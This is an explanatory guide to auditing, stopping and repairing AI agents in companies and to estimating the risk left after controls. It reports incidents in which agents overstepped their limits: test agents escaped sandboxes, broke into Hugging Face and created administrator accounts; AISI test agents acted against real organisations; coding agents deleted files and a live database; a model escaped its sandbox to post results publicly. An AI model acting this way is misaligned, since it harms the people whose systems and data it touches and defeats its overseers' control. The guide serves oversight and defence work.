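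*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that explanations from every model tested helped others predict that model's behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations therefore contain information about how a model tends to decide, which makes them useful leads for an investigator, but they may still be wrong about a particular payment.

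An investigator can test a lead by rerunning the task in a safe copy of the system with the suspected cause removed. If the invoice agent cites a misleading email in its explanation, the investigator can delete the email and see whether the agent still proposes the new bank details. The investigator needs to run the test several times because the agent may act differently each time.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their audit record. They note that its form varies between models, that it can expose private information, and that a provider's contract may forbid storing it. A company that keeps the reasoning should label it as the agent's own account and store it apart from the evidence of what happened.

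### Privacy, secrets and storage

The most complete record would contain every email, invoice and database result the agent read, but it would also expose the company's most sensitive data to anyone who broke into the log. OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decisions needed to review an action, while removing or protecting private content. The payment entry above follows this advice by identifying the invoice without reproducing it and giving only the last four digits of the account.

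A thief could use a valid credential found in a log, so Kasselman and colleagues advise recording a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token itself. A fingerprint alone would not protect a bank account number, which is short enough that someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number until one matched. A company should therefore use a secret key in the calculation or encrypt the number.

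*aiAuthZ* reconciles deleting personal data with keeping a log that nobody may alter. It encrypts the sensitive content and calculates the chain from fingerprints of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain can still be verified, and the log still shows each decision and its outcome. But an auditor can no longer read the email that led to the change of bank details, so the company should keep such content for at least as long as a supplier could dispute a payment.

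Encryption can also limit what an auditor sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a company can reveal three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. But anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can read every event in it.

At 512 bytes per event, the protective data for an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day come to about 1 MB a day, but the documents and model inputs that give context for its decisions can be far larger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies the links that show which information led to which action as the most resource-intensive part to record and search at scale. The stationery dispute was resolved using those links, so a company might keep them for payments, changes to bank details and outside messages, and store less about routine searches.

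### When a provider runs the agent

A company that runs its own harness can decide what to record. When a provider runs it, the instructions, context and tool calls may exist only in the provider's systems. OpenAI advises customers to find out what evidence the provider can supply. Zhao suggests buyers ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it.

The customer can still record whatever reaches its own systems. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want each service to log the request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. The customer's accounting system can therefore show that the agent changed a supplier's bank details, even if only the provider can show which email the agent had just read.

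Before relying on a provider's records, a company can run a harmless test payment, ask the provider for every record of it, and see whether it can trace the payment to the person who requested it.

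## How is an agent stopped and its damage repaired?

An audit trail can show which records an agent changed, but someone still has to stop the agent and correct the records. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to extend the payment terms of 40 suppliers from 30 days to 60. The agent misreads the request and starts changing the terms of all 1,200 suppliers in the accounting system. OpenAI's guide divides the response to an incident like this into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Here, the company has to notice the error, halt the agent, cancel its access, restore the old terms and fix whatever control let the error through.

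### Stopping an agent does not cancel its authority

Stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Another service may still hold a valid token after a task ends, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

Suppose the invoice agent gives a payment service a batch of 20 payments at 10:00, with a credential valid until 10:15. An employee stops the agent at 10:02, but the service has its own copy of the credential and keeps paying. If the employee revokes the credential instead, the service may refuse the remaining payments, but the agent can continue with work that doesn't need the credential, such as editing files. Neither step recalls a payment the bank has already accepted.

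Revoking an agent's credentials may not end its access at once. Some systems check with the issuer on each use that a token is still valid. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. OpenAI therefore advises companies to stop issuing new credentials, end the affected sessions, notify the systems that accept the old credentials, and then verify that access has ended.

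An agent may also have created its own access, which a company would miss if it cancelled only the credentials it had issued. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. More than seven hours later, at 00:55 on 20 July, they deleted an administrator account that an agent had created on the afternoon of 19 July. In all, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

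OpenAI's guide recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority so that useful work can continue. For the invoice agent, that could mean suspending payments but still letting it read invoices. This makes sense when the company knows what the agent has access to; otherwise, a broader shutdown is safer.

### Harm grows with speed and delay

If an agent makes harmful changes at a steady rate, the total is

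rate × (time to detect + time to stop).

Suppose the agent changes 30 supplier records a minute, an alert comes after 10 minutes, and an employee stops the agent two minutes later. The agent will have changed 30 × (10 + 2) = 360 records. If those include all 40 suppliers the clerk meant, the other 320 changes are wrong.

Halving the detection time would reduce the total to 210 changes, and stopping the agent as soon as the alert came would reduce it to 300. A cap of 50 changes an hour would limit the total to 50, because the agent would reach the cap after 100 seconds, long before anyone noticed a problem. The cap should apply to any 60-minute period. If it resets on the hour and the error begins at 9:55, the agent can make 50 changes before 10:00 and another 50 after. A cap this low also slows legitimate work, so an employee would have to raise it temporarily for a large update.

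Some agents can do damage before a person can stop them. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. At that rate, someone who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,600 files.

### How long detection and stopping take in practice

Companies rarely publish their response times. Two of the most detailed reports concern tests of agents' hacking abilities, in which the testers had switched off some safeguards. The agents' behaviour in these tests is a poor guide to their behaviour in ordinary business use, but the response times are still informative.

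Agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The activity had already gone unnoticed for more than two days, so a faster response to the alert would have made little difference. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test.

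OpenAI took longer to stop its agents. Its monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until five and a half hours later. The agent created its administrator account during that gap. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened about a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, but it found another version still running on 29 July. A company needs a complete list of its running agents to be sure it has stopped them all.

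*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool had also raised an earlier alert, on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to agents in a test, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity continued and made an internal service unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their return to service.

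An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says serious alerts now page a responder within minutes on any day. The company also rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon disputes press reports that link its outages to AI coding tools. In February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that a tool Amazon's cloud customers use to manage costs had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. According to the Financial Times, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

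Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured the access controls, which could have caused the same problem with any tool. It called the interruption brief and said it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can choose a destructive step and succeed only because its permissions are too broad. In its reply, Amazon did not say whether Kiro chose the deletion, and it gave no times for detection or recovery. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

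In March, Amazon issued a second statement, about outages on its shopping site. It said that none involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A similar incident occurred at Meta that month, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. An agent posted advice on an internal forum without permission, an employee followed it, and unauthorised staff could see sensitive data for nearly two hours. Stopping the agent would not have ended either incident, because a person had made the harmful change.

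Ordinary automation can cause larger failures. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also describes a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

### Which effects can a company undo?

How much a delay matters depends on whether the company can undo the effects.

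| Effect | What the company can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state | A deleted file with a good backup; a supplier's old payment terms |
| Compensable | Offset the effect without erasing it | A mistaken payment that the supplier refunds |
| Irreversible | Limit further harm | Customer data that an outsider has read |

The same action can fall into different classes. A mistaken payment is compensable if it went to a regular supplier, but probably irreversible if it went to a fraudster who has emptied the account. A deleted file is reversible only if a usable copy exists. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the reported loss of a finished season and months of work.

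An action can also become harder to undo over time. The company can easily restore the old payment terms at 10:30, but if its weekly payment run uses the wrong terms at noon, some suppliers will be paid late, and restoring the records will not make up for the delay. Meta could close off the exposed data, but it could not make anyone forget what they had read. Meta says it has no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

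### Making mistakes easier to undo

Delayed deletion makes many deletions reversible. When an agent asks to delete something, the system hides it and schedules the real deletion for later, so anyone who notices a mistake before then can cancel it. Railway's 48-hour delay can be too short. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday, the data is gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The delay should be longer than the longest period in which nobody checks, and the agent should not have permission to shorten it.

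A delay does not protect data that an agent overwrites, such as the payment terms, so the system has to keep earlier versions of each record.

Staging changes lets a person catch a mistake before it takes effect. The agent prepares its changes as a batch, which the person compares with the live data before applying it. Abdelwahab says Railway's dashboard works this way and lets users discard individual changes. He sums up the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". With staging, the clerk who asked for 40 changes would have seen a list of 1,200 and rejected it.

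Once money has moved, the company needs a compensating transaction, which is a new action that offsets the old one. If the agent pays a $400 invoice twice, the accountant leaves the second payment in the books because it happened, then asks for a refund and records it as a separate entry. Each repair should have its own reference number so that the system can reject a duplicate submission, which could otherwise cause a second refund.

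Restoring an entire backup can undo good work. Last night's copy of the supplier records has the right payment terms but lacks everything employees have entered since. It is safer to use the audit trail to list the agent's 360 changes, keep the 40 the clerk wanted, and reverse the other 320 after checking whether anyone has since edited those records.

### A clean-up that destroyed a live database

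An agent trying to fix a mistake can make it worse. Alexey Grigorev describes this happening in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, his account of how his course platform, DataTalks.Club, lost its database in February 2026.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what it manages. The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also left Terraform's list on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building duplicates.

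Grigorev noticed and cancelled the command, then told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied the old list over so it could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current list with the old one, which included the live course platform. It then suggested that deleting everything through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items individually. Grigorev let it proceed, and Terraform deleted the platform, including two and a half years of student work.

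He had stopped the agent's first mistake but left it with permission to delete live systems. Abdelwahab argues that this pattern is common and that an agent, unlike a person who asks for help, tends to keep going after a mistake. This is one engineer's observation, and he offers no measurements.

The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, software builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. This test proves that the backup opens, but not that all the data is there, so a company should also compare record counts and a few known entries with the live system. Work done since the last nightly backup can still be lost. Grigorev's backup runs at 2 a.m., so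 a deletion at 11 p.m. could lose 21 hours of work.

### Which responses to automate

OpenAI advises automating only well-defined containment actions that people have approved in advance, and leaving serious or unclear incidents to human judgement. For the invoice agent, software could pause the payment queue, suspend the agent's credential and make the supplier records read-only. A person would decide whether to restore a backup, delete duplicates or request refunds.

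False alarms are one reason for this division. A false alarm that makes software pause the payment queue delays a few payments, but one that makes it restore a backup may overwrite a morning's correct work. Containment also has to be tested, because suspending a credential that other systems share could halt work unrelated to the agent.

Some repairs are safe to automate within limits. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes systems that try automatic recovery first, then have an AI system investigate, and finally page a person. For example, a company could allow one automatic restart and call an employee if the fault returns.

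### Stop drills

A stop drill tests whether the company can halt an agent and repair its work. OpenAI recommends holding drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. In a discussion exercise, participants talk through an invented incident. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says that two such exercises in 2025, about losing control of an AI system at a leading laboratory, showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what the models could do. Discussion can reveal that nobody knows who may stop an agent, but not whether the payment system will reject a stopped agent's token. Engineers have to test that by causing a harmless fault on purpose and watching what happens.

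The company could run the supplier example in a copy of its accounting system. A drill might produce these results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| First wrong change to alert | 10 minutes |
| Alert to decision to stop | 90 seconds |
| Decision to the agent's last change | 30 seconds |
| Last change until every system refuses the agent's credentials | 13 minutes |
| Last change until the records are restored | 95 minutes |
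| Wrong changes correctly reversed | 318 of 320 |

In this case, earlier detection would prevent far more harm than a faster decision. The 13 minutes suggest that tokens last too long or that systems don't check for revocation. Someone also needs to find out why two records were not restored correctly.

One drill is not enough, because response times vary. If five drills take 4, 6, 7, 9 and 48 minutes to produce an alert, the median is seven minutes, but the agent could have changed all 1,200 suppliers during the 48-minute delay. Some drills should take place at night or at weekends without warning, and someone other than the agent's usual administrator should run the response.

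Drills should also test the tools responders will use. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used a model on its own servers instead and advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

The last thing to practise is deciding when to restart. On 5 July, two weeks before it stopped the tests for good, OpenAI took the compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

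## How is the risk that remains after controls estimated?

Drills show how quickly a company can stop an agent and repair its work. Before letting the agent run, the company also needs to estimate how often harm will get past every control and how much that harm will cost. The arithmetic is simple, but some of the inputs are little better than guesses.

### The basic calculation

For one kind of harmful action, the expected loss per task is

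attempt rate × share that pass every control × average loss.

Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in one task per 1,000, an assumed rate chosen only for illustration. Its one control is a guardrail that misses 17% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's permission check did on a small set of real overeager ones. Harm then completes in

0.001 × 0.17 = 0.00017

of tasks, or 1.7 tasks per 10,000. If each case costs $1,000 on average, the expected loss is 17 cents per task.

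A company should make this calculation separately for each kind of harm, because a single average can hide the most expensive one. The invented figures in this table also add up to 10 attempts and 1.7 completed harms per 10,000 tasks.

| Harmful action | Attempts per 10,000 tasks | Share that pass | Completed per 10,000 tasks | Average loss | Expected loss per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
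| Paying a bill twice | 8 | 20% | 1.6 | $400 | $640 |
| Replacing a supplier's bank details | 2 | 5% | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Replaced bank details make up 6% of the completed harmful actions but 76% of the expected loss, because a fraudster can collect every payment until the supplier complains. If a company lowered its guardrail's overall miss rate by catching more duplicate payments, most of the risk would remain.

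### Where the attempt rate comes from

The attempt rate is usually the least certain number, because a company sees mainly the attempts that its controls catch. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents gives a rough comparison. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that about 1,000 sessions out of tens of millions had triggered a moderate-severity alert over five months, and that no session outside deliberate tests had triggered the highest level. That is at most about one session in 10,000, and many of the alerts came from those tests. The figure leaves out anything the monitor missed or rated as minor, so it does not show that an attempt rate of one in 1,000 is too high for another company's agent.

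A company can work backwards from what its guardrail blocks. If the guardrail blocks *b* harmful actions and misses a share *m*, the agent attempted

*b* / (1 − *m*).

Suppose the guardrail blocks 83 harmful actions in 100,000 tasks, excluding false alarms. If it misses 17% of harmful actions, the agent attempted 100 and completed 17. If it misses 81%, the rate Ji and colleagues measured for auto mode on vague administrative requests, the agent attempted about 437 and completed about 354. The log of blocked actions is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking a random sample of the actions the guardrail allowed.

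### How much a small test can prove

A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the true miss rate. Even if the attempt rate were known exactly, the first example's estimate of how often harm occurs would therefore range from 0.9 to 3 tasks per 10,000. This range accounts for chance but not for any bias in how Anthropic collected the 52 actions.

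A test with no failures also leaves a range of possible rates. If an agent fails in a share *p* of tasks, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about

3 / *n*.

If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about one in 1,000. The true rate could still be that high, because an agent that fails one task in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 about one time in 20.

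Much smaller tests are common. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) recorded no successful destructive calls in 15 runs of coding agents, but the 95% intervals for the true rate still reached 20% or 22%, depending on how they were calculated. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that even a couple of thousand runs often produce no failures, which does not show that the failure rate is zero.

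In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often a flawed system would pass a test with no failures.

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% |

If an agent passes 520 tests without a failure, that is good evidence against a failure rate of one in 100 but almost no evidence against one in 10,000. Suppose a company thinks its agent is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 tasks or once in 2,000. After 520 tests without a failure, it should still see a 44% chance that the rate is one in 1,000. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,600 such tests to shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate.

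These figures assume independent tests, but test writers often produce many versions of one case. An agent that handles one invoice from a supplier correctly will probably handle 24 similar ones correctly too. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by

1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *k* is the number of tests in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 tests count as about 880. The upper limit after a clean run rises from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 290. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate.

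Better tests can help more than extra ones. Suppose skilled testers would trigger a harmful action in 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones. Their failure to trigger one would then be nine times as likely with an acceptable agent as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 tests without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that an agent's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. The 90% and 10% are invented, but a company can measure its testers' success by giving them an agent with a known flaw. If they rarely find it, their failure to find a flaw in the real agent is only weak evidence that the agent is acceptable.

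### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

If a guardrail misses 10% of harmful actions and a reviewer misses 40%, then 4% get past both, provided the reviewer does as well on the actions the guardrail missed as on the rest. The share may be higher, because actions that one check misses may be harder for the other to catch too.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers allows a direct comparison. The testers missed 910 of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier missed 116. If the two had failed independently, both would have missed about

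1,053 × (910 / 1,053) × (116 / 1,053) ≈ 100.

In fact, Anthropic's figures show that both missed 110. The difference looks small because the testers caught so few commands overall. But at their usual rate they would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, and they caught only six. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large less than 1% of the time.

The correct calculation multiplies the classifier's miss rate by the testers' miss rate on the commands that the classifier allowed:

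11.0% × 94.8% = 10.4%.

A company that wants to know what its reviewers add should therefore test them on actions that its guardrail has missed.

Two automated checks can overlap far more. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models on 560 actions that a guardrail should block. Each model judged whether to allow an action.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
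|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

About half of what one judge missed, the other missed as well. Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same result. For two checks with equal miss rates, that number is

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(single miss rate),

which for the two judges is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. All four judges together were worth fewer than two independent layers, and choosing judges from different companies helped little. The rules and one judge were worth about two layers, probably because they work in such different ways. But only seven actions got past both, so Yang does not claim to have proved that they fail independently.

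Improving one check may also not improve the controls as a whole. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but it caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A company that buys a more accurate guardrail could get the same result, so it should measure the share of actions that pass every control.

How a company counts referrals to a person can also change the estimate. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. If a reviewer refused 60% of the referred actions, the true rate would be about 4.8%.

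### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are so rare that no practical test will produce one. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so each input has some probability of producing a failure, even if it is only one in a million. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed on an input. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability of failure for each test input, then use those measurements to forecast how high that probability will be for the worst input in a much larger set.

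Suppose an agent is tested on 1,000 invoices. For about one in 100 of them, the chance that it pays the wrong account is at least one in a million, and for the worst invoice the chance is one in 10,000.

| Worst invoice among | Chance of a wrong payment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

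One in a million is 10⁻⁶ and one in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in invoices reduced the exponent's size by a third. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third, which gives about 10⁻²·⁶⁷ and then 10⁻¹·⁷⁸. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest-risk inputs instead of relying on two points.

Tests of the method mainly used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method was also used to forecast which instructions would lead a model to choose harmful actions, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Its forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. This result may not carry over to agents at work, because they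 act through tools rather than choose from listed answers.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a company deciding whether to deploy, but an estimate that rough is still far better than treating zero observed failures as zero risk. The main practical obstacle is measuring the probabilities. Jones and colleagues usually calculated them directly from the model's output probabilities, which a customer may not be able to see. The alternative is to run each input many times, which took them 100 to 500 runs per input.

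The forecast also fails if the test lacks a rare kind of input that real use contains. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the forecast to real user messages marked as toxic, predicting the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. No forecasting method could solve this if a model's behaviour on rare inputs is unrelated to its behaviour on common ones.

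Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to fail more predictably. They repeatedly divide a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. They use the small set to forecast the worst results in the larger one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. The training allows only changes that would lower an input's risk, because a model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming worse. When they removed this restriction in one experiment, the forecast improved but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

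The method was tested on a language model that had to keep a password secret and on a simulated agent that had to avoid traps on a grid. In both cases, the risky inputs were so rare that the small test set usually contained none.

| Test | Reduction in squared forecast error | Reduction from ordinary training against the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password | About 60 times | Less than 6 times |
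| Avoiding traps | 14 times | 15 times |

The password result is a clear improvement, but ordinary training did just as well on the grid. On the toxic messages, a version of the method that changed the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Schwarzer and Niekum mostly used artificial tasks and trained language models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so a model's developer can use it, but most companies that use the model cannot.

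Importance sampling takes a different approach, which is to make failures common enough to count. Researchers alter a model so that it fails more often, then give each failure less weight according to how much more likely the alteration made it. If the altered model fails 30 times in 1,000 runs, and each of those failures was 100 times as likely as in the original, the original's estimated failure rate is

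(30 / 1,000) / 100 = 0.03%,

or three in 10,000. This can save a great deal of testing, because some harmful replies appear only after 10,000 or more attempts at the same request, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the approach in order to judge whether residual risk is tolerable. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test, so anyone who tries it needs a well-isolated system.

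### Ratings by judgement and scores from a model

Many companies lack the data for these calculations and rate risks by judgement instead. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) set out a method for this, the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. A company lists the agent's components, design and capabilities, and matches them to a register of known risks. It rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and applies controls to those that reach its chosen thresholds. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

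In one worked example, an agent searches the web and writes research reports. The risk of prompt injection from a malicious website scores 4 for impact, because the harm could spread beyond the agent. It scores 5 for likelihood, because such attacks have worked in practice and require no access to the company's systems. The company's thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so the risk needs controls. Of 38 risks that could apply to this agent, 10 reach the thresholds, and they lead to 17 controls.

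Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even after that. A filter trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and two capabilities may together create a risk that neither creates alone. Their review helps a company find such gaps but does not measure them. Two managers may both score a likelihood as 3 when one means once a month and the other means once a year. The thresholds can also exclude a rare but ruinous risk. Thresholds of 3 and 4 would exclude a risk that scored 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, even if, like the replaced bank details, it accounted for most of the expected loss.

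Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, calculate a score instead. Their formula, FRIESA-K, applies to one path along which a failure could spread through a system:

risk = (*F* × *R* × *E* × *S* × *A*) / *K*.

Here *F* is how often the threat arises, *R* how easily it can reach the system, *E* how easy it is to exploit, *S* how severe the final outcome is, and *A* how far the harm spreads. *K* measures the effect of controls:

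*K* = chance of catastrophe without the controls / chance of catastrophe with them.

If a guardrail cut completed harms from 10 to 1.7 per 10,000 tasks, *K* would be about 5.9 (10 divided by 1.7). Karim and colleagues obtain *K* from a model in which a system moves at set rates between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic.

For a bank's loan-processing agent, the controls lowered the modelled chance of catastrophe from about 30% to 22%, so *K* was 1.34, and the final score was 966,412. A warehouse robot scored 2,563,283. Karim and colleagues state that these scores are not calibrated to monetary or physical losses and are useful only for comparison. When they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, one in 20 of the loan agent's simulated scores exceeded 2.3 million.

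Comparisons can still help a company decide where to spend money. Karim and colleagues weakened the loan agent's controls one at a time and found that weakening detection raised the score most. That ranking depends on the values someone chose for the model, so a company should check whether reasonable changes to those values alter the ranking. Karim and colleagues also warn against treating overlapping controls as separate, which would exaggerate *K* just as multiplying miss rates exaggerates the protection from two similar judges.

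ARC is more useful for finding risks that a company has not considered, and FRIESA-K is more useful for comparing controls for a failure the company already understands. Neither produces an amount that the company could weigh against the savings from using the agent. The company needs the basic calculation for that, with ranges instead of single numbers.

### When tests do not resemble real work

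All of these estimates depend on test cases that resemble the agent's real work. A test with no failures limits the estimated failure rate only for the kinds of input it contains. An agent could pass 3,000 tests on typed invoices but fail on every handwritten one. Kaur compared two widely used test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Because the real queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent real attacks.

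A set of rules can have a much higher miss rate in areas it was not written for. The rules Yang tested missed about 6% of harmful actions in two collections that the rules' developers had used to improve them, but 52.9% in a third collection that covered such areas, including cloud accounts and databases.

Old test results can also stop applying as agents become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, in limited internal use, behaved in ways the company's tests had not detected. In one case, the model was told to post its results only in the company's chat system. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier, so an attempt rate measured on them would have been far too low. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures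 into new tests and added monitoring of whole sessions before it restored limited use.

A company can make its tests more realistic by drawing them from its own past tasks and by starting with a small deployment in which people check the results. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another source of evidence, in which a reasoning model reads users' responses for signs that an AI system has done something wrong. This can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test.

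The risk from deliberate attacks is harder to estimate because attackers choose what to try. Suppose a guardrail stops 99 of 100 ways of wording a fraudulent instruction. Its miss rate is 1% if attackers choose a wording at random, but an attacker who finds the wording that works can use it every time. Attackers may then also try more often, because the attack is profitable. Yang's results come from fixed examples, and he warns that even a well-matched pair of checks offers no assurance against an attacker who targets actions that both checks miss.

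For attacks, a company can instead assume that every guardrail fails and use the blast radius as its estimate. With the invoice agent's daily cap and reviews, the company could lose up to $5,000 between reviews, however often attackers try, plus the cost of any data the agent could disclose.

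## How does the remaining risk grow over many steps, tasks and agents?

Even if a harmful action gets past every control in only one task out of 10,000, a company whose agents handle 50,000 tasks a year should expect one about every ten weeks.

Suppose each task fails with probability *p*, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all *n* tasks succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

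1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

and the expected number of failures is *np*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the risk builds up as follows.

| Tasks | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (one working day) | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1,000 (one week) | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 (ten weeks) | 1 | 63% |
| 50,000 (one year) | 5 | 99.3% |

The number of failures varies from year to year, but about 98% of years would bring between one and ten.

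To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 5%, the company would need a failure rate of about one in a million tasks. By the rule in the previous section, demonstrating that rate would take about three million test tasks without a failure. Few companies can run that many, so they should plan for a few failures a year and use enforced limits to prevent any that would be too serious to accept.

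### When agents fail together

Agents that share a model, a prompt or a faulty permission may all fail at once, and the average failure rate does not show this risk. For example, suppose two fleets each have 50 agents, each agent handles 1,000 tasks a year, and each failure costs $1,000. Failures in the first fleet are independent. The second fleet has no failures in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year a fault in the shared prompt makes one task in 100 fail.

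| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 5 | 5 |
| Average loss a year | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 0.7% | 99% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | About $12,000 | $500,000 |

Risk analysts call a small chance of a very large loss "tail risk". The second fleet has far more tail risk, but it also has a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure, so its record would probably reassure its owner.

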